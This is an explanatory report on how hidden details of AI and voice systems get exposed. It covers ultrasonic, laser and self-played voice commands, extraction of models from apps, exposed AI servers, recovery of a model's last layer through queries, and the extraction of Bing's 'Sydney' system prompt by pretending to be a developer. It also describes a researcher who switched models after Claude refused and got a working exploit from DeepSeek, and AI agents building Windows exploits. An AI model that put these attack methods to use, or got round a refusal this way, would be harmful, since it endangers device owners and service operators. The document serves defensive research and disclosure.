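The team also hid a microphone under the table so that the attacker could hold a conversation with the phone. They told the assistant to lower its volume and then to read out a text message containing a login code, quietly enough that five volunteers who weren't looking at their screens noticed nothing, though the microphone could still pick it up. A login code sent by text has most of the qualities of a good key, because it is short, random, secret and quick to expire, but it failed here because the assistant read it aloud to anyone who asked.

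Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *SUAD*. High and low frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts a command as it crosses the table. The team trained a model to apply the opposite distortion beforehand, so that the command would arrive clear. They tested the method on six phones, including Samsung's Galaxy S24 and Huawei's Mate X6, both released in 2024.

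The median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for carrying out a command. The 2020 method woke the same phones at most 74% of the time. The table below gives the distance at which half the commands still worked.

| Tabletop | Yan and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 110 cm | 158 cm |
| Glass | 95 cm | 145 cm |
| Plastic | 55 cm | 127 cm |
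| Steel | 49 cm | 121 cm |
| Fibreboard | 45 cm | 113 cm |

These distances depend heavily on the set-up. The 2020 team had reached at least 95 cm on a thin sheet of steel, about twice as far as its method reached in the later test. Doubling the thickness of a wooden board from 10 mm to 20 mm cut the new method's success rate from 84% to 33% at the higher of two power settings.

The attacker also has to get equipment into the room, which a colleague or cleaner could do in an office but a stranger on the internet could not. Liu and colleagues used six microphones to locate the phone from the sound of someone putting it down, and imitated the owner's voice using about five seconds of their speech.

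### Laser light

Microphones in voice assistants also respond to light, which travels much further than ultrasound. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) used a laser beam whose brightness varied in the same pattern as a sound wave. The team opened one microphone and found two causes. Light striking the chip produced an electrical signal, which disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque glue. Light striking the membrane that normally vibrates with sound also produced a signal, probably by making the membrane move.

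The team tested 17 devices and counted a device as reachable only if it recognised four different commands three times in a row. The table shows some of these devices. The US legal limit for laser pointers is 5 milliwatts (mW), though the team bought pointers online that were far stronger than labelled.

| Device | Least power needed | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
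| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | Too weak | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | Too weak | 10 m |
| Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | Too weak | 5 m |

The "at least" figures are the lengths of the corridors the team worked in. Success fell sharply with distance. The Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 m, 27 of 40 at 25 m and none at 27 m.

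In a more realistic test, the team stood in a bell tower at night and aimed a 5 mW laser at a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 m away. The command worked through a closed double-glazed window. An attacker can therefore command a smart speaker from outside the building, contrary to the common assumption that anyone close enough to give a command is already inside.

The attacker needs a clear view of the device and has to hit a small opening. To do this, the team used a telescope and a telephoto lens. A wide beam made aiming easier but had a range of only about 10 m. Phones are harder targets than smart speakers because they need a stronger beam and people move them around. Someone in the room might also notice the spot of light, the speaker's indicator lights or its spoken reply.

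Smart speakers did little to check the commands they received. Those from Google and Amazon blocked purchases by voices they didn't recognise, but let the same voices unlock doors. Some locks also required a spoken PIN. One popular smart lock set no limit on wrong guesses through Google's assistant, so the team wrote a program that spoke every four-digit PIN in turn. Each try took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 would take about 36 hours. The program succeeded in opening the door. Alexa allowed only three wrong guesses before it required the owner's phone app. A four-digit PIN can be adequate only with such a limit.

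### A speaker that carried out its own commands

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found in *Alexa versus Alexa* that an Amazon Echo would carry out spoken commands played through its own loudspeaker, so the attack needed no laser or ultrasonic equipment. An attacker could play the commands through a fake radio station, which the owner had to be tricked into opening, or from a phone connected to the Echo by Bluetooth. Connecting the phone took a visitor about 25 seconds and needed no PIN, and the visitor could reconnect later.

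The Echo lowers its volume when it recognises the wake word, which ruined longer commands. In its first tests on an Echo Dot, the team never managed to dial a phone number. It then found a second flaw that kept the volume up, and used it to switch lights off in 14 of 15 tries, call a chosen number in 11 of 15 and change a calendar in 8 of 9. All five attempts to buy something worked, although one bought the wrong product. The paper's headline success rate of 99% applies only when nearby objects reflect the sound back to the speaker. In other positions, the average was above 50%.

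People can hear these commands, which is the attack's main weakness. In tests in three homes, everyone in the same room noticed them, but nobody more than one room away did. The attacker therefore has to wait until the owner is out or asleep. From outside, the team reconnected and gave commands in all three homes, twice through two walls at a distance of 8 m.

The team also wrote an Alexa app that impersonated the assistant. It passed on the owner's requests, read back real answers, and recorded all 41 commands that the participants gave. Everyone noticed that the Echo had become slow and sometimes gave the wrong answer, but the attack stayed hidden because people expect these devices to misbehave, and the participants blamed a bug. Only one person restarted the Echo.

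Esposito and colleagues reported the flaws to Amazon, which rated them as medium severity. Self-issued commands were less of a surprise than commands sent by laser, because engineers had already thought about part of the problem. The paper cites a 2018 patent document on how to stop a speaker from triggering itself.

### Why a secret recogniser made no difference

None of these attackers needed to know anything about the recogniser's weights, and Esposito and colleagues assumed no knowledge of its internals. They also tried disguised recordings like those in the previous section, but these worked too rarely to be useful, so they switched to plain synthetic speech. An attacker who sends a normal command needs no surrogate model and doesn't have to worry about transfer. The attack is likely to work better against a more accurate recogniser.

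The differences between devices came mostly from the hardware. All the iPhones that Zhang and colleagues tested ran Siri, but the maximum distance for a command ranged from 4 cm to 175 cm. After their attack failed on a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, Yan and colleagues tested whether hardware was the cause by installing the same operating system on that phone and on a Xiaomi phone that had been vulnerable. The attack still worked on the Xiaomi and failed on the Samsung, so they concluded that the Samsung's body was probably damping the vibrations.

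The recogniser has some effect on how much laser power an attack needs. Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at the same microphone on a Facebook Portal and needed 1 mW to give commands to Alexa, but 6 mW for Facebook's own assistant. Hiding the recogniser wouldn't preserve that advantage, because an attacker can measure the power needed without knowing why it differs.

An attacker can also locate the microphones by buying the same model or finding a video of someone taking it apart. Sugawara and colleagues found that their laser attack worked on other units of the same model without adjustment. The hardware layout is therefore a secret shared by every unit sold, and it has the same weaknesses as the DVD key.

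Ignorance of these channels protected owners for a while, but the facts behind the attacks were public. Engineers knew that amplifiers distort sound, and Alexander Graham Bell had shown in 1880 that light can produce sound in materials. Some microphone makers even covered their chips with opaque resin, though this was uncommon in smart speakers. The protection lasted until someone capable used these facts, as with the encyclopaedia article on picking Bramah's lock.

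The published research showed manufacturers what to fix. Sugawara and colleagues informed eight companies, including Google, Amazon, Apple and a major microphone supplier, and published on a date agreed with them. The papers also identified the parts at fault, such as microphones that let ultrasound in and chips exposed to light. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted most ultrasonic commands, which showed that resistance was possible, but this was probably luck because the later iPhone 7 Plus accepted such commands from 18 cm.

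The makers didn't necessarily act on this information. The Galaxy S24 and Mate X6 came out seven years after Zhang and colleagues published, and both still accepted ultrasonic commands in the 2025 tests. The flaw is hard to fix partly because a software update can add a check for suspicious sounds but can't replace a microphone. Phones already sold may stay vulnerable for as long as people use them, so the earlier argument for delaying publication when repairs are slow applies here too.

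## Surveys and incidents in which deployed AI systems lost their secrets

Surveys of apps and servers give a better idea of how well companies guard the secrets in products already on sale than laboratory attacks do, because those attacks show what skilled people can do to a system they have chosen. A few well-known incidents also show what happened after a secret got out.

### Models inside phone apps

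An app that runs its model on the phone gives every customer a copy of the weights. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores, found models in 1,468 of them, and checked how developers protected those models. Encrypted data looks random, so the team measured the entropy of each model file and identified encrypted files using a threshold of 7.99 bits per byte, out of a possible 8.

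By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) had no protection, and anyone could get their models by downloading and unpacking the apps. Developers on Google Play did worst, encrypting models in only 26% of the apps that had them, compared with 66% in the larger Chinese store.

Encryption has the same weakness here as it had on DVDs, because the phone must decrypt the model to run it. The team ran encrypted apps on its own phones and used standard tools to copy the decrypted models from memory. The simplest method worked for 12 of the 15 models that the paper describes individually. It copied the model just before the app freed the memory, which worked because the developers hadn't wiped the memory first. One lending app had encrypted its models twice, and the team still extracted them.

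The team extracted models from 18 of the 29 apps in which it got the model to run, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). It couldn't get the model to run in 53 other apps, in some cases because the app required a local phone number or bank account. Those obstacles wouldn't stop a local thief. But the team also chose many of the apps because their models were popular, so 62% isn't a good estimate for encrypted apps in general.

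The same 18 models, protected in the same way, appeared in 347 of the 866 apps with encryption because many developers buy from the same few suppliers. One model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps. Anyone who extracted it from one app could mount white-box attacks on all 81. Some lenders use such models to verify borrowers, so an attack could help a fraudster apply for a loan in someone else's name.

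Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies, and five replied. One hadn't realised that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect theirs.

Later researchers repeated the exercise on a larger scale. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), one team extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Another built DeMistify, a tool that automatically used the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%) without the developers' permission. iPhone developers don't seem to have been more careful. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that only 10.63% of models had any obfuscation, which makes a model's structure hard to read.

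The same review notes that some advanced extraction methods work in the laboratory but often fail on real apps. *THEMIS* (2025) describes retrying an earlier method on several apps with encrypted models. It sometimes failed because the developers had written their own decryption routines, which the tool didn't recognise. The researchers then looked for these routines by watching which functions each app called while its model ran. An unusual routine can therefore defeat a ready-made tool, but it gives much less protection against someone willing to study the app.

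### AI servers on the open internet

People who run a language model on their own server sometimes leave it open to strangers. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login required before the web server passes a request on. The figures come from Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software.

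Some of the other 98% may still have required a password or key, because some programs check for one themselves after the web server lets a request through. The security company Intruder tested access more directly on over 5,000 servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting language models, and found that 31% answered without a login.

The most thorough independent count, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers only Ollama. The team scanned the internet daily for a year from February 2025. Ollama has no built-in login. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, changing one setting opens it to the internet. Xu's team counted an address as exposed if it gave a valid Ollama reply, and asked only which models and which version it was running.

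On an average day the scan found 13,254 exposed addresses, and over the whole year it found 152,137 different ones. The yearly total is so much higher because 26% of the addresses appeared on only one day and half appeared on five days or fewer. Some owners probably switched the server off, while others may just have received a new address.

Other counts differ even more, partly because they cover different software. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* gives a figure from SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* gives a broader count from Censys alone. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) is an academic study.

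| Count | What it covers | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, average day | Ollama on its usual port | 13,254 |
| Paganini, from Mysterium VPN | AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Xu and colleagues, whole year | Ollama on its usual port | 152,137 |
| SC Media, from SentinelOne and Censys | Ollama | 175,000 |
| eSecurity Planet, from Censys | 43 AI tools | 294,000 |
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | Self-hosted language-model services | 320,012 |

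The 36,769 figure therefore falls between the highest and lowest counts, and nobody can say whether it is too high without knowing the period and software it covers. The studies all found many exposed servers. Xu's daily count rose by 53% over the year, and the Censys count rose from about 183,000 in October 2025 to 294,000.

These scans also show that keeping an address unpublished gives little protection. An ordinary internet address has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion of them, and Xu's team tried them all every day. Moving Ollama to an unusual port adds at most 16 bits for an attacker to guess, because there are 65,536 ports. The scan would have missed such a server, as would any attacker who checked only the usual port. But Intruder found its targets by searching public logs of website certificates for names that began with "ai" or "llm". An attacker who has a server's name only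 needs to try the ports on one machine.

Known flaws in exposed servers also tend to go unfixed. Xu's team looked at five security fixes for Ollama and found that between 0.4% and 2.9% of the addresses running older versions had upgraded by the end of the study. The servers' owners didn't meet Anderson's condition that someone fixes each flaw at once.

The counts don't measure how many servers were attacked. They may also include honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers, so the number of real servers is uncertain. The security company Wiz had this problem when it counted LiteLLM gateways, which pass requests from a company's software to the AI models it pays for. Wiz found 3,074 gateways in February and more than 85,000 in August, but thought most of the August ones were honeypots or test systems, the news site The Hacker News reported in *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed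 LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026).

In the February scan, 294 gateways accepted "sk-1234" as the administrator's key. This is the example key in LiteLLM's setup guide, which includes a note to replace it. On 191 of these gateways the owner had set no key, so any value would have worked. On the other 103 the owner had kept the example, which gave no protection because it is public. Anyone with administrator access can read the keys for every AI service the gateway uses and see all the prompts and replies that pass through it.

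Evidence of real attacks comes from individual cases. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes someone who, in March 2026, was scanning the internet for ComfyUI, another AI program, and installing cryptocurrency miners on badly configured servers. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway and concluded that the attackers probably got in through the part exposed to the internet. They could then run commands near where the gateway kept its keys. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz observed intruders in other attacks searching the running program for its master key.

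A gateway's owner can cancel stolen keys and issue new ones, but cannot make prompts secret again once an intruder has read them.

### Weights recovered through ordinary queries

A company that keeps its model on a well-guarded server can still lose part of it through the model's answers to queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries.

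The attack relies on how a language model calculates its next word. The model condenses the text so far into a list of hidden numbers, then multiplies that list by a large table of weights, called the last layer, to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Ada has about 50,000 possible fragments but only 1,024 hidden numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Suppose a model had one hidden number and three words in its vocabulary. Its scores for the three words would always be in the same ratio, such as 2 : 5 : −1, and anyone who saw a few sets of scores would notice. They would then know the table of numbers in the last layer except for its scale, because a table of 2, 5, −1 with a hidden number of 3 gives the same scores as a table of 4, 10, −2 with a hidden number of 1.5. With 1,024 hidden numbers, the attacker has to collect more than 1,024 sets of scores and calculate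 how many of them are independent. That count equals the number of hidden numbers, and the same calculation gives the table, again except for changes that don't affect the scores.

OpenAI returned only the few highest scores for each query, but it also let customers raise the score of any word. The researchers combined these two features to work out the remaining scores. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, they found the length of the hidden list and estimated that recovering the whole table would cost under $2,000.

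The team told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Both could do this quickly because they only had to change what customers could request or see, without retraining anything. The researchers kept the length for gpt-3.5-turbo out of the paper, but a separate team led by Matthew Finlayson published an estimate of about 4,096 the same month.

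The other layers stayed secret, so nobody could run a copy of the models, and OpenAI had retired ada and babbage by the time the paper came out. Still, the attack showed that a few convenient features can expose millions of weights that the company thought it was hiding. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that other researchers have worked out how a model picks words from its scores.

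### System prompts

Getting a system prompt out of a model has usually been much easier. In February 2023, a day or so after Microsoft announced its new Bing chatbot, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to print its instructions, which included the code name Sydney and a rule against revealing the instructions. Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine. When Liu's first request stopped working, he got the prompt again by pretending to be a developer.

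The leak embarrassed Microsoft but didn't let anyone into its systems, because the prompt contained rules of behaviour and no passwords. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security advice, drew the same distinction in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords and access keys where the model can't read them.

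OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt sets a daily limit on transfers. A customer who learns the limit might try to persuade the chatbot to ignore it. If the bank's ordinary software checks every transfer, the attempt fails whether or not the prompt has leaked. OWASP therefore wants checks on what a user may do to run outside the model, in code that gives the same answer every time.

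Some developers have stopped hiding their prompts. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI followed in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Outsiders can notice such a change more easily when the prompt is public. But published prompts are not always complete. Anthropic's left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which users extracted.

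Publishing the prompt also means a company doesn't have to guess who has already read it. An app maker who rents a model sends the prompt to another company's server with every request, and that server may not be secure. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three companies that host AI models. Filters that block users' requests for the prompt don't prevent this kind of theft.

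### Burger King's advertisement

A voice assistant's wake phrase can't be a secret, since every customer has to know it. On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second television advertisement in which an actor dressed as an employee said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The phrase activated nearby Google Home speakers, which read out the beginning of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper.

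Until then, owners had relied on advertisers not to do this on purpose. Google already knew it could happen, because its own Super Bowl advertisement had set off some speakers two months earlier.

Within about three hours, the speakers stopped reacting to the advertisement, although they still answered when a person asked the same question. Burger King and its advertising agency then made new versions, which set off the speakers again that evening. Google didn't explain how the block worked, but it had probably taught the speakers to recognise only the original recording. Like the defences that researchers tested only against old attacks, the block failed against new ones.

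The advertisement did little harm because it only asked a question. But the answer came from a Wikipedia page that anyone could edit, and people quickly rewrote it, in one case adding cyanide to the ingredients, until Wikipedia's editors locked the page. Later that month Google updated the Home to distinguish its users' voices and personalise their answers, but the speaker still accepted commands from strangers.

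### Cylance's malware detector

Cylance sold an antivirus program that used a trained model to detect malicious files. The company kept the model's details secret, but the program ran on customers' computers. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass it.

The researchers started with Cylance's public talks and patents. They then turned on detailed logging in their own copy of Cylance's malware detector to see how it scored files, and reverse-engineered the software. This led them to a second component that could overrule the main model if a file looked enough like certain trusted programs, including a popular video game. When they added text from the game to the end of a malicious file, the file still did its damage but the detector scored it as safe. The trick worked on all ten of the widespread malicious programs they tried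 first, and on most of a larger set of 384.

Cylance had probably added the second component to stop the model from blocking harmless software. Hiding it kept most attackers from learning about it, but also kept outside experts from pointing out that anyone could copy text from a game. The component was a real example of the same problem as the hypothetical test command that skipped the phone check.

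Cylance fixed the flaw quickly. Skylight published on 18 July, and CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, lists only versions from before 21 July as vulnerable. Cylance said that it had removed the features an attacker could most easily manipulate and added a check for tampering. It also pointed out that the trick defeated only one part of the product. Customers who had turned on other protections, such as those that watch what a program does after it starts, still had some defence.

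### Apple's NeuralHash

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos people were uploading to iCloud, its online storage service. Each phone would run a model called NeuralHash, which turns a picture into a 96-bit code, or hash. The hash is meant to stay the same if someone resizes the picture or changes its colours slightly. The phone would compare this hash with an encrypted list of hashes from known illegal images.

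Thirteen days later, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published instructions for extracting the model. Apple had included it under a disguised name in iOS 14.3, the iPhone software released the previous December, and it went unnoticed for about eight months, until people knew to look for it. Within hours of the post, another researcher had used the model to make a collision, a picture with the same hash as a completely different one.

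Anyone could now try to make an innocent-looking picture that matched an illegal one and send it to an enemy. Apple had planned for false matches, however, and had several protections behind the model:

| Protection | Effect of the leak |
|---|---|
| Encrypted list of hashes on the phone | A forger still needed the hash of a real illegal image |
| No action until an account had about 30 matches | A forger had to get 30 pictures into the victim's account |
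| A second, different hash on Apple's servers | None, because phones never held it |
| Review by a person | None |

The threshold mainly protected against accidental matches. Apple had found three false matches in 100 million ordinary photos, but cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average, and if matches were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than 1 in 10³². They aren't entirely independent, since people often take several nearly identical photos in a row. The threshold also does little against a deliberate attack, because a forger can make 30 collisions almost as easily as one.

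The second hash was a much bigger obstacle to a forger. Although it was a hidden design rather than a key, it had some of a key's advantages. Apple could replace it on its own servers without updating any phones, and an attacker had no way to test pictures against it. If one forged picture in 1,000 matched it (an invented figure), a forger would need about 1,000 tries to get one through and would never learn which one it was. A reviewer would then see that the picture was harmless.

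Apple planned to use the second hash and the reviewer only on pictures that had already matched, so neither would have caught illegal images altered to avoid a match. Lukas Struppek and colleagues showed in a 2022 paper on NeuralHash that a person could use the extracted model to alter images until their hashes changed. NeuralHash was the only protection against this kind of evasion, and the leak let evaders test their changes at home.

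Apple replied that the extracted model wasn't the final version and that it had always intended to let researchers inspect the algorithm. After strong privacy objections, Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, so no real attacker ever tested the protections.

### Siri's wake-word model

Five years later, Apple's voice trigger lost some of its secrets in much the same way. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's phones, tablets, computers and television boxes. The files included a recent version of the "Hey Siri" detector, which they found in the system software for iOS 26.1, which anyone can download.

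They recovered its exact layout, a network with five layers and 163 possible outputs, and the method Apple had used to compress its weights. None of this required breaking encryption. Across the whole collection, at least 368 files had readable weights, although many are copies of the same model on different devices. The automatic test for readable weights was rather lenient. It passed 13 wake-word files in which every value it sampled was the same, so the evidence that those weights are readable is weaker than the evidence for the layout.

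The researchers didn't try to wake a phone with what they had learned. If the weights are usable, an attacker no longer needs a surrogate for the detector, but still has to get the assistant to do something after waking it.

Changing a model was much harder than reading one. Apple stores the models that come with the system in a sealed part of the phone's memory, where even an intruder with full control of a running phone can't alter them. Agyemang and colleagues disabled the seal on a test device and changed 16 bytes in a model that makes suggestions to the user, which reversed its answer to seven of eight test inputs. They saw no sign that the device checked the weights before using them, so only the seal prevented such changes.

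The component that turns text into numbers for the filter that sorts American users' text messages stayed secret. The researchers couldn't find it in any of the files, so they substituted their own, and they warn that the real filter may be harder to fool than their tests suggest.

The filter for Indian English was complete, and it classified all 20 of the team's ordinary test messages correctly. Adding invisible characters changed its answer for 13 of them. That attack altered only the text, so a spammer could have found it by trial and error without opening the file. The team also wrote ten phishing messages and ran them through Apple's filters without disguising them. The filters labelled eight or nine as ordinary business messages.

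## Tests of how fast AI agents recover hidden software details

Software companies usually sell a program as a binary, a file of machine instructions that computers can run but people struggle to read. They keep the readable source code private. A reverse engineer can work out what a binary does, but this used to take an expert days or weeks, and the delay protected customers. In 2026 researchers began to measure how much of that delay remains when AI agents do the work.

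### Comparing Windows before and after a repair

Anyone with the versions of a program from before and after a security update can compare them for differences that point to the flaw. Customers are at risk until they install the update, though in the past they often had weeks to do so. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. The security firm Mandiant looked at 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

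Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn an update into a working attack. They chose 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. These were too recent for the models to have learned about them in training. Each model received what an attacker would have on the day of the update: the binaries from before and after it, a rough reconstruction of the source code, a list of the changed functions, and Microsoft's short public notice. It also had a test computer running the vulnerable version, but no internet access.

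The first goal was to crash the test computer with a prototype that used the flaw. The second was full privilege escalation, going from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Each model had three tries at each flaw, and the researchers retested the results on a fresh machine to rule out cheating.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, produced working prototypes that crashed the computer through 18 of the 21 flaws. It produced the first in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. It gained full control through eight flaws, at about $2,000 each, which took 18 hours according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic's publicly available models, with their safeguards switched off, crashed the computer through 13 to 15 of the flaws but never gained full control.

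The team ran a similar test on 18 flaws in Firefox, a browser whose source code is public. An attack counted as full if it made the browser's JavaScript engine, which the team ran separately from the rest of the browser, execute the attacker's code.

| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox, public source code | Windows, hidden source code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that it used to cause a crash | 14 of 18 | 18 of 21 |
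| Time to the first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to all the crashes | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours |
| Flaws that it turned into a full attack | 8 of 18 | 8 of 21 |
| Time to all the full attacks | About 12 hours | About 18 hours |

The agent took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long on Windows as on Firefox, which suggests that hidden source code slowed it by about that factor. Anderson's λ, the same kind of factor for people looking for bugs, was 3 to 5. The comparison is very rough because the programs and flaws were different. Microsoft also publishes the names of its functions, which helped the agent, and preparing the reconstructed code took about two more hours. λ could be much larger for unpatched flaws, since no update shows where they are.

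Keeping its code closed also helped Microsoft by preventing outsiders from seeing a Windows fix before its release. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts each fix into its public source code before it releases the updated browser, with a median gap of 19 days in this sample. Mythos Preview could have had its first full attack within an hour of the fix appearing, 18 days before users could install it. Once Microsoft releases a Windows fix, though, its managed update service typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, so the agent would still have finished its attack well before many customers received the fix.

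These times assume an attacker who works on all the flaws at once and counts only the fastest of three tries. All 21 Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. No human team attempted the same task, and WannaCry's 59 days include any time the criminals waited before attacking. The test also didn't cover finding targets or avoiding detection, which attackers have to do.

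### When a rumour is enough

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, fixed a flaw in one of its web libraries that could let visitors read files outside a website's shared folder. According to OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), the developers received a private report on 11 August, put the fix online for discussion on the 14th and released it on the 20th. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that his own website was receiving probes for this type of flaw about ten minutes after the fix went online.

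Whoever sent those probes could have read the fix. Madhavapeddy then gave an AI agent only a vague description of the problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused to help, so he switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wrote a working attack in under a minute, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. He concluded that he could have exploited the flaw well before the public fix.

A rumour helps an attacker by narrowing the search. If an agent needs ten minutes to check each file in a 300-file library, checking them all takes 50 hours. A rumour that points to three files cuts this to half an hour. The attacker also knows there is something to find, so they won't waste days on a program with no flaw.

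This was one test on one flaw of a well-known type, in code the agent could read. The same hint about a program on a private server would have helped the agent much less. The timing of the ten-minute probes is suspicious, but they are weaker evidence because scanners send similar requests to websites all the time.

The finding poses a problem for embargoes, in which developers agree to keep a flaw secret until they have released a fix. Willison thinks open-source projects can't keep their current embargo practices if attackers move this fast. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, agrees that "a mere rumor" is enough and repeats Willison's conclusion. Neither proposes a detailed replacement. Madhavapeddy suggests repairing flaws and releasing fixes faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

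An embargo on a Linux flaw had already failed in May. Linux developers sometimes publish a security fix without labelling it as one and explain it only to a closed group. According to *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026), one person linked to such a fix without comment. Another worked out the flaw from the code and published a working attack on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end.

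Faster releases also require people to prepare them. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, is quoted by Willison as saying the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in the past month. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. At that rate, Anderson's assumption that makers fix each bug immediately looks even less realistic.

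### Has AI ended obscurity?

Some writers conclude more broadly that designers should now assume attackers will understand their product. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ окончательно разрушает «безопасность через неясность»* ("AI is destroying security through obscurity for good"), discusses an article on the subject in The Register. The argument is that obscurity was never reliable, but reverse engineering was hard enough to keep ordinary attackers out of some systems for years, whereas AI agents can now explain unfamiliar programs, device software and rare protocols to anyone who asks.

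There is strong evidence that AI agents can recover hidden details of software that an attacker can copy. Antipov describes how the owner of an HP laptop used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to take apart the laptop's startup software. The owner found the mechanism that protected it from changes and opened 55 hidden settings. In *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, Zorz (2026) reports that the security company Intezer rebuilt source code for the chat program Slack and Apple's Finder from the versions shipped to customers.

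The models are also still improving. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the binary problems on its first try and 99.2% within four tries. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%, respectively.

Unusual software may be harder for AI agents. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by Schneier and David Lie, argues that language models do best on programs similar to those in their training data, such as popular browsers. It predicts that Mythos will do worst on systems like industrial controllers, medical devices and regional banking software, unless an attacker who knows the field guides it. The essay did not test this prediction. SRE-Bench is some evidence against it because the benchmark used private programs, though private programs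 can still be quite ordinary.

Antipov mentions a US warning in August about attacks that used AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. But those controllers are widely used, and the attackers also had open software libraries for communicating with them. The case shows that industrial equipment isn't safe, but it is weak evidence about a system that only one factory uses.

The cost of attacking a rare system may protect it more than the difficulty does. An attacker who spends $2,000 on a Windows flaw can use the result on every machine that lacks the update, while the same amount spent on one small firm's booking program gives access only to that firm. But this protection is shrinking. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) puts the cost of an AI audit at tens to low hundreds of dollars when the agent uses an openly available model and can read the source code.

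Antipov also argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders. The password company 1Password had AI generate 6,080 candidate fixes for six complex flaws. Of these, 26% fixed the flaw without significantly changing what the program did, while 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both. If every candidate had the same 26% chance of being good, a team would need about four on average to get a good one. Recognising the good one is harder, and a team that can't may release a fix that reveals the flaw to attackers without removing it.

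### Code and weights that never leave the server

In the Windows test, the agent had copies of the program and its patch, and a computer that crashed visibly when a prototype attack worked. An attacker has none of these if the code runs only on a company's server, where the company can patch it without giving anyone two versions to compare. An agent also can't take apart model weights it doesn't have. The fast times in these tests therefore don't apply to a well-guarded server.

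Attackers can still learn about a service when its server code is private. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, points out that a web service sends large parts of itself to the user's browser, including program code, the format of requests to the server, and some of the rules for checking what users type. An attacker can also study the phone app and the service's behaviour. Server programs usually contain open-source libraries, like the one Madhavapeddy repaired, and anyone can read the fixes to those. Someone may also leak or steal the code, and ordinary answers can reveal some of a model's weights, as the attack on OpenAI's ada and babbage showed.

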